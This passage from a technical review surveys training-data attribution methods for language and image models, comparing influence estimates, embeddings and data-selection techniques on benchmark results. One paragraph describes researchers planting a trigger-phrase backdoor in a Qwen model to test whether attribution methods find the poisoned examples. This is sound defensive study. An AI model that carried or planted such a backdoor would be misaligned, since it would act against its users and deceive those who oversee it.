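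AirRep transfers to other models to some extent. An encoder trained only on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as the best gradient-based methods for Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. This suggests that models of one family fine-tuned on the same data share much of what determines influence. Like any external embedding, the encoder can't capture what is peculiar to a single model. Sun and colleagues tested it on fine-tuning, not pretraining.

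#### Learning from gradients instead

*Influcoder* avoids the thousands of training runs by training its encoder on the cosines between LoRA gradients for a sample of training examples and queries. With a 4-billion-parameter target model, 300 examples were enough for the encoder to outperform gradient scores computed on smaller substitute models. Including set-up time, the encoder becomes faster than one such method after scoring about 7,100 examples and faster than another after about 25,000.

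One test used a set of toxic examples as queries to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 training conversations. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. LESS, the best gradient-based method, scored 0.66, the trained encoder 0.65, the same encoder without this training 0.54, and hidden-state similarity 0.40. LESS took 80 minutes, while the encoder took about six, including four for set-up.

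The evidence is weaker than for AirRep because these tests didn't involve retraining. An encoder that copies gradient rankings also copies their errors, and these gradients had no curvature correction. The main ranking test also averages each training example's influence over 800 queries before computing the correlation, so it barely tests whether the encoder gets individual queries right. The encoder performs much worse on kinds of data it wasn't trained on, so its training data has to include examples of the data that someone later wants to search.

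#### The same idea for image generators

Researchers trained embeddings for attribution in image generation before doing so for language models. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) paired training images with generated images they had influenced, and trained a linear layer on existing image features to bring each pair closer together. The features did well above chance even without this training.

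In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding from gradients and then tested it by retraining. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps. Their gradient-based method, TID, estimates how much the model's denoising output around a generated image would change if the model were trained without a given image. It uses a Kronecker-factored curvature approximation like the one in EK-FAC. The estimate is squared, so it measures the size of the effect but not its direction.

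The trained embedding, TIDE, reduces the diffusion model's hidden states to as few as 768 numbers. In each training batch, TID scores every pair of images, and TIDE learns to rank them in the same order, with the most weight on the top of the ranking.

To test each method, Liu and colleagues removed the 2% of training images it ranked highest for each query, retrained the model from scratch and regenerated the query images from the same noise. They used the AUC to measure how well the resulting changes could be distinguished from those after random removal. CLIP and DINO are general image encoders, and DINO learned its features without labels. DAS is an earlier gradient-based method. MUCS makes the model unlearn the query and measures which training losses change, much as Ko and colleagues' method does.

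| Score | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Generic similarity is far behind on the first two datasets. On MS-COCO, DINO matches DAS and is close to MUCS, and even TID is only slightly ahead of it. How much a generic embedding misses depends on the data, as it did with SafeRLHF.

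TIDE keeps most of TID's accuracy, takes milliseconds per query, and uses four to five orders of magnitude less computation than TID. Before the first query, it requires training with gradients from TID and computing embeddings for the whole training set. A trained TIDE works only for the model and dataset on which it was trained. Liu and colleagues also note that no general theory explains when hidden states contain enough information to substitute for gradients.

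#### What plain similarity leaves out

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, work out a case in which plain feature similarity is exactly an influence. Take a model whose output is $w \cdot \phi(x)$, with fixed features $\phi$ and trainable weights $w$. Suppose one training step raises the output on training example $j$, whatever that example's label. The weights move by $\eta\,\phi(x_j)$, and the output on the query changes by

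$$\eta\,\phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j)$$

Plain similarity leaves out the error signal that training gets from the label, as well as information about which aspect of the query's output needs explaining. Li and colleagues found that adding these two signals to hidden-state similarity closed much of the gap to gradient-based methods.

### Groups of examples

The LDS adds up the scores of single examples, and so do most methods when someone asks about a group. Examples can be redundant, in which case the group has less effect than the sum, or they can reinforce each other. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for this. Write $u_j = H^{-1} g_j$ for the parameter change associated with example $j$, apart from the factor $1/N$, and $u_S$ for the sum of these over a group $S$. If $H_i$ is the Hessian of the query's loss, removing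 the group changes that loss by about

$$\frac{1}{N}\, g_i^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^\top H_i\, u_S$$

The first part is the usual sum of influences. The second contains a product for every pair of examples in the group. Adding examples instead of removing them changes the sign of only the first part.

Suppose adding one example changes the query's loss by −0.10 through the first part and +0.02 through the second, for a total of −0.08. Adding two identical copies doubles the first part and quadruples the second, so the total is −0.20 + 0.08 = −0.12. The second copy lowers the loss by only 0.04, half as much as the first.

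For a two-class classifier, each product is the agreement between two examples' residuals multiplied by a similarity between their inputs. This is the same structure as gradient similarity, but between two training examples. Similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels reinforce each other because they help locate the boundary. Similarity between training examples therefore matters for predicting group effects, even when similarity to the query predicts influence poorly.

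Heo and colleagues compared the estimate with retraining on six combinations of dataset and small model, using groups of similar examples. The estimate had a higher rank correlation with the retraining results than the plain sum did in every case, by up to 0.67. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as the plain sum.

However, the new term corrects only for curvature in the query's loss and still relies on a first-order estimate of how far the parameters move. In the earlier one-parameter example, that estimate was ten times too small when all nine training examples with the answer 1 were deleted. For a query whose answer is also 1, the deletion raises half the squared error by 0.495, but the plain sum predicts a rise of 0.009 and the corrected estimate predicts 0.013. Basu and colleagues' second-order method addresses the parameter change, but adding their term to the new estimator made little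 difference in some of Heo and colleagues' tests and made its results substantially worse in others.

The LDS rarely exposes this kind of error. If ten documents state the same fact, a random half of the training data omits all ten about once in a thousand draws. A test with 100 subsets will usually include none that lack the fact, so a method can get a high LDS and still be badly wrong about the effect of deleting all ten documents.

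Redundancy matters most when people choose data by influence. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection. Selecting the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, below the 63.0 from random selection. Two methods based on embedding similarity averaged 61.1 and 61.8, and selection with the interaction term averaged 66.9.

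About two thirds of the gap between standard influence and random selection came from one set of school mathematics problems, where standard influence scored 19.4 and random selection scored 46.8. The two similarity methods did best on that task, with about 58 each. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, standard influence picked images from only a few classes when the budget was small, so a classifier trained on them couldn't learn the other classes. An influence estimate could therefore be accurate for each example and still produce a poor selection.

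### How firm the yardstick is

Random differences between training runs limit the LDS that any method can reach. If the seed causes as much variation in the measured outputs as the choice of subset does, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging five runs per subset, as Park and colleagues did, raises the limit to about 0.91. An LDS of 0.18 may therefore be better than it looks, and figures from two studies are hard to compare unless both averaged the same number of runs per subset.

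Another option is to fix the training run and measure each example's effect within it. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, differentiates the final loss on the query through every optimiser update. For a fixed seed and data order, this gives the exact derivative of that loss with respect to each example's weight. The derivative gives only a first-order estimate of the effect of removing an example completely, so that estimate may still be wrong.

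In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested it on small language models learning multi-step arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. That compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but their LDS was 0.17 to 0.22, which is close to chance with 12 subsets.

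MAGIC was very accurate over short stretches of training. Across four 100-step windows, with retraining from the same checkpoint, its median LDS was at least 0.99 in three and at least 0.86 in the fourth. Gradient similarity at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same subsets. These figures can't be compared with AirRep's 0.26 because they cover only a small part of one run.

The accurate rankings were specific to the run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of the same text blocks had correlations of at most 0.09 with the original ones. An external embedding gives the same ranking for every seed, so it can't match all of these rankings. At best, it could predict an example's average effect over many runs.

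Patterns across whole types of data did repeat from run to run. Deleting all the worked examples reduced the model's score on held-out problems to 0 out of 200, compared with 148 after random deletion. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so a similarity score would probably have found them too. Deleting simple arithmetic facts, which look less like the test problems, lowered the score to 126.

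Gradient-based estimates also depend on how well they model the optimiser. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing one example from a single update while keeping the rest of the run the same. Most trajectory-based methods assume plain gradient descent, although developers usually train language models with the optimiser AdamW. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate tested, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.48 to 0.84. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model at the highest learning rate, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. Higher learning rates and longer stretches of training made the estimates worse, while random variation from the hardware contributed little to the error.

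Even exact measurements of influence can disagree if they define it differently. Li and colleagues separate three choices: which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, what to change about the training example, and how to train afterwards. They tested these choices on a simple classifier of clothing images, where they could compute the effects accurately. Rankings based on the query's loss differed from rankings based on the score of the correct class. The effects of one training step were nearly uncorrelated with the inverse-Hessian estimate of the effects of training to a new minimum. Gradient similarity approximates the effect of one step, and the influence function approximates the effect of training to a new minimum, so the two can disagree even if neither is wrong.

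In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, hidden-state similarity either matched TracIn or fell well behind it, depending on how Li and colleagues measured behaviour. They planted a backdoor in which a trigger phrase leads to a chosen wrong answer, but only in certain contexts. They then tested how well each method found the poisoned training examples, again using the area under the precision-recall curve. Hidden-state similarity scored 0.49. TracIn scored 0.48 when they measured behaviour by the loss on the whole response, and 0.87 when they used the model's score for the answer token alone. Hidden-state similarity also flagged 21% of the harmless examples that contained a trigger, twice the rate of random selection, while the answer-token version of TracIn flagged 0.1%. Removing the 10% of examples that this version ranked highest and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from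 81% to about 5%.

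## Tracing outputs to known sources

In known-source tests, researchers prompt a model for a fact and measure how highly each method ranks the documents that state it. They know which documents those are because they either planted them in the training data or used a corpus in which the sentences stating the fact are labeled.

### Real and made-up facts

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first quantitative benchmark of this kind. They fine-tuned a 580-million-parameter mT5 model on Wikipedia sentences that each had a name blanked out. The queries stated the same facts in template sentences, such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ___". The main results cover only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, since it had probably learned those from the fine-tuning sentences.

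Computing gradients for every training example would have taken too long. For each query, the researchers scored a smaller set of candidates:

- every example that states the fact
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranked highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 other random examples

The set has fewer wrong candidates than the full data, so a method can score higher on it, but not lower. BM25's score is the same on both because the set includes all its top-ranked candidates.

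Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is 1 if a true source always comes first. The table gives the best settings that Akyürek and colleagues found for hidden states and gradients, on real facts and on a second dataset of made-up facts.

| Score | Real facts | Made-up facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the query | 0.145 | 0.365 |
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.643 | 0.996 |
| TracIn, with cosines | 0.486 | 1.000 |

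On real facts, word matching performed best, without any tuning. Hidden-state similarity worked best with vectors from the model's lowest layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on its context, so it was probably measuring word overlap too. TracIn did better with checkpoints from the model's original pretraining, scoring 0.624. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that its weaker results came from saturation, the shrinking of gradients once a model predicts an answer well.

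The made-up facts remove both advantages that BM25 had. They concern 5,000 invented entities, so they can't have been in the model's earlier training data. Each entity has four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and each relation between entities has two wordings, so a query and its source may share few words. Gradients beat BM25 on these facts, but hidden-state similarity did almost as well as gradients.

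### Support and influence

A document supports a fact if a reader could learn the fact from it. It influences the model's answer if training on it changes that answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues measured support and influence separately in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) and found that different methods did best on each.

TrackStar, a gradient-based method, was used to trace 5,415 facts in an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages.

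1. Compute the gradient of each passage and divide every entry by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the optimiser already tracks.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. Apply a curvature correction that also discounts directions common to all the queries, such as those that come from the question template.
4. Scale the vector to length 1, and compare it with the query's vector by dot product.

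The stored vectors for C4 take up 87 TB, but they let Chang and colleagues score every passage without a word-overlap filter.

They measured support by checking whether the top-ranked passages state the fact, using existing labels for Wikipedia sentences and a separate language model as the judge for C4. They measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They call this a tail-patch, and they averaged the increase over each method's top ten passages.

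The table gives results for 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and for all of C4. Gecko is an external text embedding. Increases in probability are in percentage points.

| Method | Wikipedia: MRR | Wikipedia: rise in probability | C4: MRR | C4: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | 0.71 | 0.252 | 1.95 |
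| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |

BM25 and Gecko were far better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. But a training step on the passages TrackStar retrieved raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as a step on those BM25 retrieved. Even the labelled Wikipedia sentences, which are all supposed to state the fact, raised it by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's passages.

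The output-layer formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a query asks for a little-known poet's native language, and the model gives the correct answer, "Dutch", a probability of 0.3. One passage says that the poet's native language was Dutch, but it has already mentioned Amsterdam, so the model gives the word a probability of 0.9 there. Another passage calls an unrelated painter Dutch, and the model gives the word a probability of only 0.2 there. The first passage's hidden state has a similarity of 0.9 to the query's, and the second's has a similarity of 0.3. The correct token then adds 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063 to the first passage's gradient similarity and 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.168 to the second's. A training step on the second passage therefore does more to make the model answer "Dutch", even though that passage doesn't mention the poet.

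Many of TrackStar's top passages partly matched a name in the fact without stating the fact. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model's answers rely on associations between names and nationalities when it has no information about the person. For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it. Some of the rest were unrelated, such as the gaming podcast notice that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was formed.

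Scaling vectors to length 1 greatly improved the results. Without this step and the curvature correction, the MRR on C4 was 0.003, often because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked first. Chang and colleagues also tested TRAK, the method that had predicted retraining results well for classifiers. Its MRR was 0.401 when each query had about 300 wrong candidates, and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. High scores on small candidate sets, including those in the 2022 benchmark, may therefore be weak evidence of how well a method searches a whole corpus.

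The tail-patch test favours gradient-based methods, because gradient similarity approximates the effect of one training step. The test also starts from the final checkpoint. If the model has already learned a fact thoroughly from a passage, another step on that passage adds little, so its tail-patch score may be low even if the model would not know the fact without it. The passages BM25 retrieved could therefore have mattered more during training than these figures indicate.

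The gap between support and influence narrowed in larger models and later in training, where TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on text that states the facts, but the gap was still wide at 8 billion parameters.

### Deleting the examples that each method finds

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested the same distinction by deleting examples and retraining. Their benchmark's three tasks are tracing facts, finding toxic training examples and selecting training data.

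The fact-tracing test used training data with some answers changed, to keep BM25 from winning through shared wording. The changes involved 20 pairs of entities, such as Microsoft and Google or Italy and Canada. In half of the training examples whose correct answer was the first entity, the second entity replaced it, so one example said that a cheese called caciocavallo was created in Canada. The queries were held-out questions to which the fine-tuned model consistently gave the swapped answer. For example, when asked where Pietro Ferrero's life ended, it answered Canada instead of Italy. The correct sources were the training examples with the same swap.

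This differs from ordinary fact tracing because the model generalised from other swapped examples, and no source states the answer about Ferrero. The sources still share some words with the output, since they contain the same wrong answer the model gave. BM25 still reached an MRR of 0.68 to 0.83.

In the table, recall is the share of the swapped examples that a method placed in its top 50. Remaining error is how often the model still gave the swapped answer after Jiao and colleagues deleted the method's top ten examples for each entity and retrained it. LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity, taking the optimiser into account.

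| Method | Pythia 1B: recall | Remaining error | Llama 3.2 1B: recall | Remaining error | Llama 3.1 8B: recall | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.179 | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.313 | 0.273 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.376 | 0.133 | 0.552 | 0.283 | 0.625 | 0.202 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.127 | 0.584 | 0.102 | 0.626 | 0.010 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.148 | 0.491 | 0.230 |
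| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.155 | 0.485 | 0.148 | – | – |

On the largest model, hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine found the same share of the sources. Deleting the examples that gradient cosine ranked highest almost eliminated the wrong answers, while deleting those chosen by hidden-state similarity left 20% of them. But LESS, another gradient method, left more errors than hidden-state similarity on the same model, and the plain gradient dot product left the most of any method, 32.5%.

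These retraining figures need some caution. It is surprising that deleting ten examples could remove nearly all the errors, since each pair had roughly 60 swapped examples on average and most of them stayed in place. The queries were also ones that the original model had answered wrongly every time, so some answers would probably change after any retraining. The comparison does not include random deletions, which would have shown how many.

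Jiao and colleagues also ran a version of the 2022 benchmark with real facts. On the 8-billion-parameter model, BM25 placed 87% of the labelled sources in its top 50, and LESS placed 4%. But removing LESS's top ten examples and retraining lowered accuracy more: the model answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 39% when BM25's top ten were removed. The smaller models showed the same pattern. This supports Chang and colleagues' distinction with a test that removes data instead of adding a training step. However, LESS may have done well because its examples mainly taught the model how to answer fill-in-the-blank questions, in which case removing them would lower accuracy on every fact.

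#### Toxic examples and data selection

In the toxicity task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used a few similar unsafe examples as queries. On the largest model, hidden-state similarity had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.989, compared with 0.627 for LESS. The two methods' scores were closer on the two smaller models, and each scored higher on one of them.

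The scores fell when the training data also contained refusals of unsafe requests. Hidden-state similarity dropped to 0.585 on the largest model, and LESS to 0.372. A refusal has much the same topic and wording as an unsafe answer but trains the model to do the opposite. Gradients often failed to separate the two, although in principle they can, as with the Canberra and Sydney examples. The score for WildGuard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, hardly changed (0.827 to 0.817).

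The methods ranked differently at finding unsafe examples than at making the model safer again. In the setting without the added refusals, Jiao and colleagues deleted each method's top 30 examples and retrained the largest model. On one set of toxic prompts, the rate of fully unsafe responses fell from 41% to 29% with hidden-state similarity and to 23% with LESS, although hidden-state similarity had found the unsafe examples far more accurately. These measurements look noisy. On another set, deleting the examples chosen by hidden-state similarity apparently raised the unsafe rate from 60% to 74%.

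Similarity did at least as well as gradients for selecting training data. In a pretraining test with a one-billion-parameter model, data chosen by BM25, hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine gave average accuracies within 0.03 points of each other. Hidden-state similarity beat gradient cosine in fine-tuning for each of three separate tasks.

### Distractors on the same topic

*DataDignity* (2026) introduces a harder test of finding the document that supports an answer. Its benchmark, FakeWiki, consists of 3,537 invented articles in the style of Wikipedia, so the source of each fact is unambiguous. It also includes "anti-documents", which cover the same topic as a source but leave out the fact that answers the question. For example, if the question is who founded an invented town, the anti-document might describe the same river and market as the source but never name the founder. A score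 that measures topic or wording will rate the two documents about equally, though only one supports the answer.

The benchmark also varies the prompts, which changes the wording of the model's responses. Besides plain questions, it uses prompts with substituted synonyms, role-play, irrelevant text or indirect requests. A method that relies on shared words may find the source of a plain answer but miss it when the same answer is worded differently.

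*DataDignity* proposes a scorer trained for this task. A small neural network turns the response and each document into vectors and compares them by cosine. Its inputs are hidden states from the model under study, text embeddings or both. Training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s_n/\tau}}$$

where $s_+$ is the response's cosine with its true source, the $s_n$ are its cosines with wrong documents, and $\tau$ is 0.05. Suppose the true source has a cosine of 0.80 and an unrelated document 0.20. The loss is about 0.000006, so the scorer has almost nothing to learn from the pair. Adding an anti-document with a cosine of 0.75 raises the loss to 0.31. The only way to lower it much is to pick up on the missing fact, because the topic is the same.

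The table shows the percentage of cases in which the true source ranked in the top ten, averaged over nine language models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The best baseline is the strongest of eleven existing retrieval methods, chosen separately for each model and prompt type.

| Prompt | Best baseline | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Substituted synonyms | 39.1 | 44.4 |
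| Role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect request | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the baseline as 35.0 and counts seven baselines, but the improvement is large either way. For prompts with substituted synonyms, a scorer that used only hidden states found the source more than three times as often as one that used only text embeddings, but text embeddings worked better for plain questions and indirect requests. The synonym result suggests that a model's hidden states depend less on exact wording than an external embedding does.

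None of the baselines uses training gradients, so these results only compare one kind of similarity with another. The top-ten measure doesn't directly test whether a method can tell a source from its anti-document, since a ranking with the anti-document first and the source second still counts as a success. The scorer was trained on responses with known sources, which are hard to get for an ordinary pretraining corpus.

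### Provenance questions and causal questions

People often want to know which document contains the information in a response. A user may want a citation, or a publisher may want to check a model's output against its own articles. Similarity works well for finding this kind of support. BM25 ranked a supporting passage in the top ten out of 365 million for 84.5% of Chang and colleagues' facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The string-matching tool OLMoTrace does this kind of search. A match lets a user read and judge the passage, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without it. *DataDignity* includes the same warning about its own rankings.

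Similarity can also help people correct a model without retraining it. Madsen and colleagues, for example, correct Steerling-8B's outputs by strengthening or weakening concepts inside the model, so the similar training data they retrieve only has to help someone understand the problem. If they planned to delete that data instead, the results from *DATE-LM* suggest that close matches could be the wrong documents to delete.

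Chang and colleagues searched for the sources of their model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. TrackStar retrieved a supporting passage for only 28.5% of these answers, and many of those answers were correct in another sense. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key said comedian. For most of the other mistakes, the top passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations.

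Fact-tracing benchmarks also need a short answer and a label for the documents that count as its source, so they don't cover traits like a tone of voice or a tendency to agree with the user, which a model could learn from thousands of documents that never mention them.

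## Choosing training data for a target task

Researchers can run data-selection tests without knowing where a model learned something. They start with a few examples of a target task, such as eight school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and a pool of hundreds of thousands of instruction examples. They use each task example, with its correct response, as a query and rank the pool by similarity to these queries. They then fine-tune a model on the top few per cent and measure how well it does on other problems from the same task.

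A good result shows that the selected examples are useful as a group, but not that each example's score is right. Very different groups can be about equally useful. Individually helpful examples can also make a poor selection when they are redundant, as they did for Heo and colleagues.

### How LESS and RDS+ work

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to this problem. Their method works as follows.

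1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, using LoRA, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's gradient for the LoRA matrices and convert it into the update that the Adam optimiser would make.
3. Shorten each update to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
4. Compute and shorten the queries' gradients, without the Adam conversion, and average them within each subtask.
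5. Compare each candidate with each subtask by cosine, and add up the cosines over the checkpoints.
6. Give each candidate its highest score for any subtask, and keep the top 5% of the pool.

For query gradient $g_i$ and candidate update $u_j$, the score in step 5 is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} \eta_t \cos\big(g_i^{(t)},\, u_j^{(t)}\big)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the average learning rate in epoch $t$. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a parameter with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. The short fine-tuning run in step 1 supplies those estimates. Xia and colleagues chose the cosine because they average the loss over a response's tokens, and long responses then tend to have small gradients. Ranking by dot product favoured short responses and produced markedly worse models.

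RDS+ uses hidden states instead of gradients. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, describe these steps.

1. Run every candidate and query through the model they plan to train, before any fine-tuning.
2. Average the final layer's hidden states over each text, giving later tokens more weight.
3. Compare each candidate with each query by cosine.
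4. Let the queries take turns, each adding its most similar remaining candidate, until the selection is large enough.

For a text of $T$ tokens, the average in step 2 is

$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t h_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{t}{1 + 2 + \dots + T}$$

RDS+ gives the second half of a 100-token text about 75% of the weight. Later hidden states can reflect more of the text, because each one depends only on the tokens up to that point. The weighting also favours the response over the prompt. Like other similarity scores, RDS+ has no error signal.

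Selecting candidates for each query in turn matters when some queries have closer matches than others. Suppose one query has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to its nearest candidates, while another query's best match is 0.5. Ranking candidates by their highest score, as LESS originally did, would select all three of the first query's matches before any of the second's.

### Larger pools

Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 selected examples for each of seven tasks. They selected first from a pool of 200,000 examples and then from the full 5.8 million. The table gives average scores over the seven tasks. GTR and NV-Embed are external text encoders.

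| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – |
| GTR similarity | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| NV-Embed similarity | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ and GTR benefited from the larger pool, which had more close matches to choose from. RDS+ also worked when selecting for all seven tasks at once. The 326,000 examples it selected gave better results than a human-curated mixture of the same size. However, the researchers didn't have enough compute to run LESS on 5.8 million examples, so the large-pool results don't compare RDS+ with a gradient-based method.

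On the smaller pool, most of RDS+'s advantage over LESS came from Codex, a set of Python programming problems, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS 19.6. Without that task, the average gap would fall from 2.2 points to about 0.6. The Codex test has only 148 problems, and each of these scores comes from a single training run.

Selecting the examples with the highest loss was worse than selecting at random, and the gap grew as the pool got larger. A larger pool probably contains more garbled or odd examples, which this rule would select. Selecting for high loss worked better in *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), where the pool consisted of long mathematical solutions. The 10,000 solutions with the highest perplexity gave an average score of 57.9, compared with 55.0 for a random selection. But they also contained nearly twice as many tokens as the random selection, and picking the longest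 solutions gave 58.7.

### Does similarity predict the loss after training?

Earlier studies of LESS and RDS+ used different pools, selection rules and numbers of examples. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) kept these fixed and changed only the vectors. They compared LESS, RDS+ and GTR on a pool of about 198,000 examples, using cosine similarity and picking examples for each query in turn. The five tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics), Codex, BBH (reasoning puzzles), TyDiQA (questions in several languages) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions).

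One experiment tested the whole ranking instead of just the top.

1. They ordered the pool by similarity to the queries and split it into ten equal parts.
2. They took the 500 highest-ranked examples from each part and trained a separate model on each set.
3. They measured each model's loss on the queries and its score on the task's test problems.

If similarity predicts usefulness, the query loss should rise from the most similar part to the least similar, as it consistently did with LESS. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same test for their own method, report a mean rank correlation of 0.887 for LESS and 0.058 for RDS+ across four models and five tasks. On BBH, the lowest loss for Llama 2 came from the examples that were least similar by RDS+.

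This test favours gradients, because LESS estimates how much a training step would lower the loss on these same queries. GSM8K has only eight of these queries, and the loss on so few may be a poor guide to how well the model does on other problems.

The test scores matched the rankings less closely. For Llama 2, higher similarity under LESS went with better test scores on four of the five tasks. But among models trained on the most similar part, those using GTR's selection scored better than those using LESS's on four tasks, despite a much higher query loss. When Nayak and colleagues split the most similar part into ten again, LESS still predicted the query loss, but the test scores hardly differed.

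They then selected the top 500 to 10,000 examples from each ranking. For Llama 2, LESS gave the lowest query loss on every task, while RDS+ and GTR sometimes did worse than random selection. LESS also had the best test scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ did best on GSM8K, and random selection was competitive on Codex at the larger sizes. When the examples came from Dolci Instruct, a newer pool, RDS+ and GTR often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, though LESS still predicted the query loss.

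The result on MMLU-Pro may reflect formatting more than knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that in the original test, many fine-tuned models failed to give their answers in the expected format, so the scores mainly measured whether models followed it. When they repeated the test with five solved examples in each prompt, all the selection methods they compared, including random selection, scored within 1.3 points of each other at 5,000 and 10,000 training examples.

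LESS's advantage also doesn't seem to depend much on the model used. Nayak and colleagues computed LESS scores with models of 135 million parameters and used the selected data to train Llama 2, which is about 50 times larger. These selections matched or beat random selection on every task and sometimes beat selections made with Llama 2's own gradients. However, selections made with another small model, Pythia-160M, did no better than random on several tasks.

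### Keeping only the output layer's gradient

LESSER, Zhang and colleagues' method, replaces LESS's gradients with the output layer's gradient, which is the product of the residual and the hidden state. For each response token, it compresses the residual to 64 numbers and the hidden state to 128, then multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. It then sums each of the 8,192 products across the response's tokens. This takes one forward pass through the original model, about as much compute as RDS+.

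Extrapolating from 10,000 examples, Zhang and colleagues estimate that LESSER would take about 3.2 hours to process the pool of 197,196 examples on one A100 GPU, and LESS about 56 hours. LESSER is 17.8 times faster and uses 9.7 times less arithmetic. A factor of four in that speedup comes from LESS using four checkpoints; LESSER is 4.4 times faster than LESS with one. The saving matters because computing gradients takes at least 97% of the compute used by LESS and the subsequent fine-tuning combined. However, LESS can store its gradients and reuse them for later tasks.

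In the ten-part test on Llama 2, LESSER had a mean rank correlation of 0.86 with query loss, close to LESS and far above RDS+. Across all four models, its mean was 0.714. The residuals therefore supply much of the information about query loss that hidden-state similarity lacks.

The test scores don't show the same gap. The table gives results for Llama 2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, averaged over three runs. Most of the figures for LESS, RDS+ and random selection come from Nayak and colleagues' experiments.

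| Selection method | TyDiQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Codex | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 53.6 | 21.0 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 43.1 |
| LESSER | 52.8 | 21.2 | 22.2 | 30.4 | 41.7 |
| RDS+ | 50.7 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 42.7 |
| Random | 52.1 | 20.7 | 17.3 | 30.6 | 41.5 |

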